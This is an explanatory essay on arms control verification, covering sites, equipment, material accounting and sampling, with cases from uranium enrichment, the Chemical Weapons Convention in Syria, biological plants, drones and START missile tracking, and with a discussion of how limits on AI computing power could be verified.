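# What to verify in dual-use arms control: sites, equipment or AI computing power

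## What can an inspector check, and what makes a good target?

Verification is how one party to an arms control agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it, mainly by detecting violations. Some things are far easier to verify than others. A silo for an intercontinental missile is a large concrete shaft in a fixed place, with one use. Under START I and START II, the strategic arms treaties that Washington and Moscow signed in the early 1990s, either side could ask the other to open its silo roofs for a set time so that satellites could count the missiles (*Coming to Terms with Security*, a 2003 handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute). A fermenter, a steel tank for growing microbes under controlled conditions, is harder to verify because the same basic tank can make beer, a vaccine or a pathogen for a weapon. An inspector who finds one still has to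 work out what it is used for.

The fermenter is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian value. Dual use alone therefore cannot explain why some agreements are verifiable and others are not, and much depends on what the inspector looks at.

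### Four kinds of target

A verification target is the thing an inspector counts or watches. It may be a site, a piece of equipment, a material or an activity.

A site is a place, such as a missile base, a reactor or a chemical plant. An inspector who finds and visits one can establish that it exists, how large it is and what it held that day. It is harder to establish what happens there the rest of the year, because an on-site inspection is "essentially just a snapshot" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Still, a senior US official observed in 1967, during the negotiations on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that a state could often locate another's nuclear facilities on its own but could usually learn what went on inside them only by inspection.

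Equipment means machines such as missiles, launchers, lathes, fermenters and computer chips. An inspector can count them, tag them and check later that they are still there. It is harder to tell what they are used for. After the First World War, Allied inspectors in Germany had to separate general machinery from machinery for making arms across 7,000 factories, many of which could produce both civilian goods and arms. The online appendix to Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, describes how one firm made artillery under the guise of railway development. Much of the machinery stayed in place, so the inspectors had to keep making surprise visits.

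A count also covers only listed items. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-23. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its own SS-23s. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the United States learned only then that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, none of them parties to the treaty, had such missiles.

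Material is what the equipment consumes or produces, such as enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh it and compare the result with production and transfer records, a method called material balance. A shortfall is evidence that someone has diverted part of the stock, but a material balance cannot reveal material that was never recorded. The method works best where a weapon depends on one scarce substance. Chemical weapons can be made from too many different substances for this to work well, so the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules, each with a different level of checking.

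An activity is what people do with all this, such as exploding a test device, flying a missile or growing a pathogen. Observing an activity comes closest to proving a violation, because the activity is often what the parties have agreed not to do. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from far away, but most activities give no such signal, and many can stop before an inspector arrives. Watching them also tends to reveal more than the treaty covers. *Technology and politics*, a chapter from a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this problem with telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Telemetry reveals how much weight the missile can throw, which the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited, but it also helps a rival estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union began encrypting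 its telemetry in the mid-1970s.

### What a check has to achieve

No verification system catches every violation, and negotiators have not usually asked for one that does. Paul Nitze, a US negotiator in the INF talks, defined effective verification as the ability to detect any "militarily significant" breach in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). In 1985, SIPRI drew much the same standard from almost forty years of arms control experience and held that no other standard could keep a verification system workable.

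What counts as "significant" is a military judgement, and people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about it. SIPRI noted that American officials in the 1960s and 1970s tended to think small changes in an already huge nuclear balance hardly mattered, so they could accept looser checks. Their successors in the 1980s thought a small advantage was valuable and asked for stricter ones. What counts as "in time" also depends on the technology. An annual visit may be enough if a state needs years to turn a civilian plant into a weapons plant, but it gives almost no warning if the state needs only a weekend.

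An inspector must also avoid making too many false accusations. Accusing every owner of a fermenter would catch every violator, but it would not distinguish them from legitimate owners. UNIDIR warns that automatic monitoring can generate needless alarms unless analysts screen the data, and that between enemies even a small or unintended lapse can look dangerous. A complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because a single sighting proves a violation. Under a limit, the inspector has to count and be confident in the total. This difference helped persuade the INF negotiators to choose zero missiles over a small permitted number.

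Even a moderate chance of detection deters cheating, because a state planning a violation cannot know whether it will be caught. Another purpose of verification is to let a state show that it is keeping its word.

States can check compliance in several ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, listening stations and other intelligence sources. US and Soviet negotiators first used the term in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and never defined it. Declarations are reports in which a state tells the other parties or an inspecting body what it has and where. Routine inspections are scheduled visits to check those declarations. Challenge inspections, which have been rare, are visits that one party requests because it suspects a violation. These methods support each other. For example, a satellite photograph that does not match a declaration gives inspectors a reason to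 ask for access.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe rate each technology on two scales to explain why these tools are enough for some technologies and fail for others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. The two authors judge it by the technology's physical appearance, whether the military version needs its own development process, how its owners deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. Where distinguishability is low, a violator can pass off military use as civilian, and the other side needs better intelligence or closer access to detect it.

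Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Technologies with many uses and a low unit cost are highly integrated. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory is not building armed drones may also learn trade secrets about power systems and get a good idea of what to bomb in a war. An agreement therefore needs more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and that monitoring exposes more when the technology is highly integrated.

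To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 weapons and weapon platforms that states have used in the modern era, from firearms to cyber weapons. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed character over time and were counted more than once, which brought the total to 29 episodes. They rated each episode on both scales, then compared the negotiating record with the theory's predictions.

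| Military use easy to tell apart? | Integration | Predicted result | Episodes | Strong support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | 2 |
| No | Low | Agreement possible, probably with intrusive inspections | 6 | 4 |
| Yes | High | Agreement possible through intelligence or restricted inspections | 16 | 13 |
| No | High | A "dead zone" where agreement fails | 5 | 4 |

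Long-range rockets are the most useful case because they moved from one row to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted extensive ground inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the late 1960s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and still flew from well-known open sites. The Americans no longer demanded inspections in the SALT negotiations of the 1970s. Other scholars credit better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a declassified 1971 US intelligence estimate, whose analysts distinguished the two kinds of rocket by their physical differences and separate development.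 If that reading is right, the silo became a good target largely because of how the Soviet Union chose to deploy its missiles.

Civil and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is separate from most other industry. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. The NPT bans non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons but allows them to enrich uranium if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect. States could accept these inspections because an inspector in a reactor hall learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civil nuclear know-how, but they raised no wider security risk in private talks with the Americans.

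Warships pose the opposite problem, because heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a freighter, but shipyards contain much that a navy wants to keep secret. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited tonnage without inspections, and governments relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. Combat aircraft and armoured vehicles are also easy to recognise but much easier to hide than warships. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe provided for inspections, within limits of time and geography.

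Anti-satellite weapons rate badly on both measures, and three rounds of talks on them between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites were becoming part of both ordinary military operations and commerce. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans refused, but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures from inspection could create an unacceptable risk. The fermenter belongs in the same row, where Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology from 1953 on. States did sign a biological weapons treaty, but they never agreed on a way to verify it.

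Of the 29 episodes, 23 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This is impressive, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the same two researchers rated the technologies and judged whether the episodes fit the theory. The evidence for the dead zone comes from only five episodes, one of which is motor vehicles. The dataset lists no agreement to limit them and, unlike for drones and cyber weapons, doesn't record that one was ever considered, so states may not have wanted a limit. The theory explains the obstacles negotiators meet more convincingly than it predicts whether they will succeed.

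### How many items to check

Inspectors can seldom open every container, so they draw a random sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the items is in violation. One random check misses with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* checks all miss with probability of about (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

The formula also appears outside arms control, for example in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a guide from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS). It is approximate here because it allows for checking the same item twice, which an inspector would not do, but the difference hardly matters in a large stock.

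If a depot holds 2,000 sealed missile canisters and 100 of them (5%) contain a banned type, an inspector who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one. Checking 59 raises the chance to 95%. If only 20 canisters contain the banned type, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same 95% chance.

Under the formula, the number of checks needed does not depend on the depot's size as long as the fraction in violation stays the same. But military significance usually depends on the number of banned weapons, and a small number in a very large stock takes many checks to find. A hundred banned items in a stock of 100,000 make up 0.1% of it, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 checks.

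The arithmetic also holds only if the sample comes from a complete list. Even a thorough sample of the declared missiles in the Soviet Union would not have found an SS-23 in Bulgaria. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) treats sampling as a game because the inspected side may tamper with the population before the inspector draws from it.

The formula also assumes that a single look shows whether an item breaks the rules. *Compliance Quantified* (1996), a textbook on data verification, calls this kind of check attributes sampling, in which any difference between the report and the observation is so clear that the probability of a false alarm is zero. Checking a canister for a banned missile comes close to this, but checking a fermenter for pathogen production does not. If a check on an item that breaks the rules detects the violation only with probability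 *d*, then *f* in the formula shrinks to *f* × *d*. Suppose that 5% of 2,000 fermenters each make a pathogen on one day in twenty and are thoroughly cleaned afterwards. Fifty-nine random visits would then have about a 14% chance of catching one in the act, compared with 95% for the missiles.

### Which part of AI computing to check

An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation that produces or changes a model, and inference is the computation that runs a finished one, for example to answer a question. Both consist of an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation). The size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP.

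AI chips are processors built for this arithmetic. Because the chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one task. A data centre is the building that houses the chips, with their power supply and cooling. A workload is the computation that a set of chips is carrying out. Total FLOP is speed multiplied by time, so a cluster half the size can in principle complete the same training run in about twice the time.

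An AI agreement could limit several of these. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two violations that inspectors might have to detect. One is an unauthorised data centre, such as one with more computing capacity than the agreement allows. The other is an unauthorised training run, which might take place in a legal data centre but exceed a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which the rules apply.

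Arms control for older weapons distinguishes sites, equipment and activities, which in computing correspond to the data centre, the chips and the workload. Computing has no real counterpart to enriched uranium. The nearest is electricity, and Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a facility's FLOP from the energy it receives, though they expect such coarse measurements to reveal only large violations. A chip resembles a fermenter in that the same hardware can train a model one week and serve customers the next.

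Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, and that AI will be part of so many other capabilities that states will refuse to open it to inspection. Their dataset does not test this directly. It leaves out components and means of production, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, which they would rate as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They excluded such cases partly because states had little reason to limit them, so counting the absence of treaties would have overstated the support for the theory.

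Their forecast also covers agreements on military AI. If a cap on the size of training runs applied to civilian and military runs alike, an inspector would not have to tell them apart. But a cap is a limit rather than a ban, so someone would still have to measure the runs. Integration would also remain a problem, since a single data centre may hold the work of many customers who have nothing to do with the agreement. An inspector could measure the building from outside and count the chips in its racks, but could not tell from either figure whether any one workload had exceeded the cap.

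## Does site inspection work when plants are small and convertible?

Uranium, industrial chemicals, microbes and drones all come from plants that can serve civilian or military customers. The plants differ greatly in size and in how quickly their owners can switch them between the two, and those differences explain much of site inspection's record.

### Enriching uranium

A state that wants material for a nuclear weapon can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium to the roughly 90% typically used in a weapon. Both routes once required plants that were hard to hide. A reactor that makes a bomb's worth of plutonium a year gives off tens of megawatts of heat. The first large American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride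 gas (UF6) through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered 44 acres.

A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins UF6 at very high speed, so the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Engineers connect many centrifuges in stages to form a cascade, and each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. Wood, Glaser and Kemp compared the two technologies in Physics Today (2008).

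| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Power use per square metre | 10,000 W | About 160 W |
| Separation factor of one stage | At most 1.004 | Typically 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Stages from natural to weapons-grade uranium | At least 1,800 | 30 to 40 |

The separation factor explains the difference in size. It is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the gas leaving the rich end of a stage, divided by the same ratio at the poor end. Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 90% uranium-235 means multiplying the ratio nearly 1,300 times. A diffusion stage multiplies it by 1.004 at most, so the job takes about 1,800 stages in series. A centrifuge has a higher separation factor, so a centrifuge plant needs far fewer stages, and each uses little power.

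A centrifuge plant is hard to find because it uses little power and leaks little gas. A hall of 1,000 square metres would draw about 160 kW, compared with 10 MW for a diffusion plant of the same area. The centrifuge hall uses about as much power per square metre as a typical food service business, so it doesn't stand out in an infrared image. The gas in most of the pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so very little of it leaks out, and instruments more than a few kilometres away cannot detect what does escape. Air sampling can therefore help to confirm a suspicion about a particular place, but it is a poor way to search a country.

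In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He based this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret British and American government studies. In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Milan (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a centrifuge plant could fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

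*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) models another possible signal, the radio waves that centrifuge motors give off. An unshielded plant with 1,000 P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani design, would be detectable from 0.5 to 3 km away. Even at 3 km, one receiver covers only about 28 square kilometres, so searching a country the size of Iran would take nearly 60,000 non-overlapping receiver positions.

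Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, proposed looking for secret conversion plants rather than the centrifuge plants themselves. Centrifuges need UF6, and a secret programme may need a secret conversion plant to make it. UF6 that escapes from such a plant forms airborne particles of another uranium compound, UO2F2, which samplers spread over a wide area might detect. The approach is sensible, but a state that diverts UF6 from a declared conversion plant would not need a secret one.

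Operators can convert a centrifuge plant to weapons production even if inspectors already know about it. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, and operators can flush a stage in less than an hour. They can then feed low-enriched uranium back through the same cascade and start producing weapons-grade uranium within days. According to Physics Today, a plant built to fuel one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Inspectors who come every few months could find nothing wrong on one visit and be too late to stop the conversion by the next.

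Permanent instruments can shorten that delay. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Glaser, Goldston and Walker (2016) considered a large commercial plant whose operator secretly reconfigures one eighth of its capacity. Using ten days of stored low-enriched product as feed, the plant could make 17 significant quantities a month, each roughly enough material for one bomb. They concluded that unattended instruments could detect the change quickly. These instruments monitor what the plant is doing, not just whether it exists, and the state has to agree to them in advance.

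### How Natanz and Fordow came to light

Iran began its enrichment programme in secret. It received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987 from a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The IAEA inspected Iran's declared nuclear sites during these years but did not find the enrichment site at Natanz. According to Physics Today, non-government sources revealed the programme in August 2002. In February 2003, Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants.

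Over the following months, IAEA inspectors learned much that the original disclosure had not revealed. They discovered that Iran had failed to report past enrichment experiments. They also found documents related to the production of nuclear weapons and traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. Iran eventually acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges with small amounts of UF6 in 1999 and 2002.

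Intelligence played a larger part at Fordow, a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence services had been watching the site before Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009. The leaders of the three countries announced its existence a few days later, and inspectors first visited in October. Iran said it planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges. Western officials pointed out that this was too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to produce material for a weapon. Iran and the IAEA disagreed about whether Iran had to declare the plant when it decided to build it or only shortly before nuclear material arrived.

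In both cases, inspectors learned where to go from someone else. Once they had access, they were effective, because an enrichment plant contains specialised machines and leaves traces of uranium that are hard to remove completely.

Iran's experience also counts against the view that centrifuges are easy to build. Iran bought a working design, but it did not begin testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, until April 2006, nineteen years after the first blueprints arrived. Iraq started its own programme in 1987 and made little progress until several German engineers helped. It tested a machine just before the war of January 1991. Both states depended on outsiders, who could have revealed the programmes. A state starting today would have better machine tools and more public information, as Kemp stresses, so it might need less help. Kemp makes a stronger case that small plants are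 hard to find than that an inexperienced state could build one quickly.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, covers an industry in which multipurpose plants are common. Such a plant may use the same reactors and pipes to make a pesticide ingredient one month and a pharmaceutical ingredient the next. Some could also make a chemical weapon or its precursors, the chemicals used to make it.

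The convention adds to its three schedules a residual category for versatile plants that make none of the listed chemicals. Governments declare the relevant plants each year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and plants above a certain output are open to routine inspection. The table combines definitions from UK government guidance (2016), thresholds published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, and counts from OPCW (2025).

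| Category | Chemicals | Inspection threshold | Inspectable at end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and others with little or no peaceful use | Any declared production facility | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | Toxic chemicals and precursors that industry uses in bulk | 200 tonnes a year | 374 | 10 (3%) |
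| Other chemical production facilities | Organic chemicals on none of the schedules | 200 tonnes a year | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

The last row matters most for convertible plants. These "other" facilities do not produce any scheduled chemical, but the OPCW inspects them because the configuration and complexity of their equipment could allow their owners to convert them to weapons production. They make up almost 88% of all inspectable plants, but at the 2024 rate inspectors would visit an average one only about once in 32 years.

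Suppose that ten of the 4,441 plants were making a weapons agent and that inspectors chose 137 plants at random to visit in a year. Under the sampling formula introduced earlier, the chance of visiting at least one of the ten would be 1 − (1 − 10/4,441)^137, or about 27%. The real selection is not purely random. For example, the OPCW gives less weight to a mixed site that it has already inspected under another category. More importantly, the estimate is generous because it assumes that a visit is enough to expose the violation.

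A typical inspection of one of these plants in 2024 took about eight inspector-days across the whole team. Only six of that year's 200 industry inspections included sampling and chemical analysis, and no industry inspections did in 2021 or 2022. A plant could also finish a batch and clean up before inspectors arrive.

The number of industry inspections held steady at 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, dropped to about 80 a year during the pandemic and recovered only to 200 in 2024. The share going to convertible plants has also fallen. The OPCW budgeted for 169 inspections of other chemical production facilities in 2015 and carried out 137 in 2024.

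The 2024 inspections recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for unresolved doubts about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and 108 led inspectors to recommend adding information to the declarations. At three sites, inspectors found that the declaration was wrong and the plant was not subject to inspection. Discrepancies also appeared in 567 of the 807 declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states that exceeded the reporting threshold. The absence of uncertainties is consistent with widespread compliance, but inspections this sparse would probably produce much the same result if a few plants were cheating.

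Another gap is that a plant making 150 tonnes a year of an unscheduled chemical falls below the threshold for routine inspection, even if its equipment could produce several tonnes of a nerve agent. Lowering the threshold would add many more plants to the list, and inspectors are already slow to get through it.

The convention addresses undeclared activity through challenge inspections. Any member state may ask the OPCW to inspect any facility on another member's territory, declared or not. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority. The council has 41 members, so the accused state would need 31 votes to block an inspection.

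No member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, although the tool is powerful on paper. During the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request one. A request risks revealing what the accuser's intelligence services know, and an inspection that finds nothing makes the accuser look foolish and the suspect look innocent. Inspectors are quite likely to find nothing if the suspect can clean or empty a building in the days between the request and their arrival.

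### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria shows what inspecting declared sites can achieve and what its limits are. The Syrian government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack on the outskirts of Damascus, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It declared 26 locations. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

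Inspectors soon had reason to think the declaration was incomplete. They compared it with samples, documents and interviews, and raised 26 issues from 2014 on. Under questioning, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, six chemical agents and a substantial number of munitions. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 issues.

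Access to buildings was not enough to resolve questions about Syria's main military research centre. The OPCW's mandate gave inspectors access to every room at two of the centre's sites, and in November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites. Six years and several rounds of inspections later, Syria had still not provided the information inspectors needed to close the case.

Inspectors made major progress in Syria only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) estimates that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in chemical weapons activities. By the time of the report, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and judged that at least four might be sites that Syria should have declared. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared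 aerial bombs and rockets at several previously undeclared locations.

The inspectors had help that their predecessors lacked. According to UN News' *Syria*, the new authorities had enabled 32 OPCW visits and supplied over 60,000 pages of records. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's top disarmament official, told the Security Council that this cooperation made the discovery possible. Even so, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo after Syria had reported the site to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

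The inspectors knew early on that the declaration was wrong and kept the question open, so it would be unfair to conclude that inspection had failed for twelve years. But finding what is missing from a declaration is much harder than knowing that it is incomplete, because a bomb or a gas cylinder can sit in any storeroom and an uncooperative government does not have to lead inspectors there.

### Biological plants

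The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Its members negotiated a verification protocol from 1994 to 2001. Under the draft, which borrowed from the chemical treaty, states would declare relevant facilities, inspectors would visit some of them, and members could ask for an investigation of a suspected violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

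Part of the problem was technical. Fermenters have both civilian and weapons uses. A plant can grow a large batch of microbes from a tiny starting culture, so a violator doesn't need to keep a stockpile or order an unusual quantity of raw material. Inspectors therefore have no good equivalent of the chemical treaty's tonnage thresholds. Finding a dangerous pathogen in a vaccine laboratory would not prove a violation, because the laboratory may have a good reason to hold it. Staff can also sterilise the equipment between batches. Iraq presented its Al Hakam plant, which made biological weapons, as an animal-feed factory.

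The negotiators also disagreed about commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, according to War on the Rocks. A drug company's most valuable secrets may include the strain it grows and how it grows it, and an inspector could carry away a sample of the strain on a swab. Governments worried that inspections of their biodefence laboratories would show an enemy which diseases they could not defend against. In return for inspections, some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, but Western governments wanted to keep them.

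The United States objected that the protocol would do little to catch a determined violator and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Supporters, including many American allies, thought that imperfect declarations and visits would still deter some violations and make others easier to question. The two American objections were hard to address together, because making inspections more likely to detect cheating would have required more visits, sampling and questions, which would have exposed more secrets. A short visit might have been enough if weapons fermenters looked different from vaccine fermenters. Politics ended the talks, but the similarity of the equipment made a compromise harder to reach.

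The members returned to the subject in December 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. Its agenda includes compliance and verification, and the group can adopt recommendations only by consensus. War on the Rocks notes that the convention still has no standing international verification regime.

### Drone workshops

Drones are less destructive than the other weapons considered here, but they are even harder to control by inspecting sites. Vaynman and Volpe put them in the dead zone, partly because many military drones look just like civilian ones.

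The war in Ukraine has shown how little space is needed to make small drones. Ukrainian manufacturers range from established companies to volunteers who build small quadcopters at home. They assemble frames, motors, cameras and flight controllers, many of which also go into hobby drones. Spreading the work among many buildings makes it harder for Russia to destroy with missiles, and would also make it harder for inspectors to find. Russia has small workshops too, but it also builds the Geran, a long-range attack drone based on an Iranian design and much bigger than a quadcopter, at a large industrial complex at Alabuga in Tatarstan. Analysts have followed the expansion of the complex in commercial satellite images.

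How well inspection works differs between the two kinds of production. At Alabuga, an inspector could count assembly lines, watch finished aircraft leave and estimate annual output reasonably well. Production on that scale would also be hard to move unnoticed.

An inspector visiting a small workshop could confirm that people were assembling drones and count the ones on the benches that day. To estimate output, the inspector would need purchase records, staffing figures or repeated visits. Often the inspector could not establish that the drones were weapons, because soldiers can attach the explosives near the front line and the same quadcopter can carry a camera for a farmer or a film crew.

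A limit on numbers would be especially hard to check. Suppose an agreement allowed a country to make 600,000 small drones a year, and a typical workshop made 500 a month, or 6,000 a year. A hundred workshops could produce the permitted total. Twenty more would put the country a fifth over the limit, yet each would look exactly like the legal ones. To prove the violation, inspectors would need to find more than 100 of the 120 workshops and get reliable output figures for each. They would learn almost nothing about the total from a thorough visit to any one workshop.

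### Where site inspection still works

These cases suggest that a site is a good verification target when it is large, specialised and slow to move or convert. Outsiders can find a large plant more easily, and inspectors can recognise what a specialised one is for. If the plant is slow to move or convert, what inspectors learned will still be true by the time governments respond.

Gaseous diffusion plants met all of these conditions. Centrifuge plants are specialised, which is why inspectors learned so much at Natanz, but they can be small and quick to convert. Many chemical plants are large enough to find easily, but their equipment is not specialised. Biological plants are typically no more specialised and can be much smaller. A quadcopter workshop can move to another building overnight.

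Defenders of site inspection reasonably reply that inspectors can make cheating harder without finding every secret plant. If inspectors regularly visit a state's declared plants, the state cannot safely use them to make weapons. It has to build a secret plant with its own equipment, staff and supplies, and every additional supplier or employee is a possible source of a leak. Chemical disarmament supports this argument. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 70,493 tonnes of the most dangerous class of declared chemical weapons. They had also confirmed that all 97 declared production facilities had been destroyed or converted to permitted uses. Syria hid a good deal, but it also lost most of the industrial base it had declared.

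A list of declared sites also makes intelligence more useful. Without one, a government that discovers a centrifuge plant has to show that the plant is meant for weapons. If the agreement requires states to declare every such plant, an unlisted one is a violation whatever its owner says it is for. The accusation against Iran over Fordow relied on this rule, which is why Iran disputed the date by which it had to declare the plant. The rule can work even when inspectors are unlikely to find the secret site themselves.

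How much declarations deter violations depends on the cost of a secret plant compared with the value of what it makes. Even if a centrifuge hall costs only $20 million, a state must still obtain uranium, convert it to gas and find engineers who can keep the machines running. Each step gives others a chance to notice, as happened with Iran and Iraq. A biological programme may need only a modest laboratory and a few skilled people, so declarations add less to its cost. Declarations add almost nothing to the cost of making quadcopters, because a violator can put a few workbenches in an undeclared building.

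## What is gained by tracking equipment and materials?

A secret workshop cannot operate until machines and materials reach it, so inspectors who cannot search every building can try to track these instead. They can watch the factory that makes the machines, or add up what a country has bought and ask where it went. Governments have tried this with missiles, nuclear material, Iraq's dual-use equipment and Iran's centrifuge parts.

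### Numbered missiles and a watched gate

Missiles on trucks move, so they are harder to count by satellite than missiles in silos. If inspectors see 40 truck-mounted missiles at one base in March and 40 at another in April, they may have seen 80 missiles or the same 40 twice.

START I gave each mobile intercontinental missile a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The treaty text in the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol* gave inspectors the right to read these numbers on deployed and non-deployed missiles. On some types, they read the number from the launch canister, the sealed tube that holds the missile. The two sides exchanged a database of their missiles and had to report changes to it. Under the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, each report gave the missile's type, its location, the date of the change and, for a mobile missile, its identifier.

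An inspector at a base could compare the numbers on missile canisters with those in the database. A missile with no entry was evidence of a violation, and one listed elsewhere called for an explanation. Numbering therefore gives a limit some of the advantage of a ban, because one unlisted missile is enough to expose a secret stock, even if nobody knows its size. To make such a sighting more likely, either side could, seven times a year, ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open at chosen bases, according to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*.

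The numbers are most useful if every missile enters the record when it leaves the factory. For this reason, American monitors lived beside the gate of the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia, first under the INF Treaty and then under START. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, which the plant had assembled, but let the plant keep assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside.

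According to DTRA, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, monitors at the gate could observe and measure every vehicle that came out, and look inside any vehicle large enough to hold a missile that the treaty covered. Under the INF Treaty, they could also use radiographic imaging to see inside a canister without opening it. START did not allow imaging, but monitors still measured and inspected each canister and read the identifier on every SS-25 and SS-27.

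Under this arrangement, monitors watched one gate instead of searching the Soviet Union. It worked partly because the missiles were so big that monitors could wave most cars and vans through. To build a secret stock of new missiles, a state would have needed a second, hidden assembly plant. START addressed that possibility with suspect-site inspections, the only kind that still applied at Pavlograd in Ukraine after the plant there stopped assembling SS-24s.

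Monitors at a factory gate cannot count what left before they arrived. The SS-23s found in Eastern Europe in 1990 had gone abroad before the INF monitors came to Votkinsk, so even perfect monitoring there would not have revealed them.

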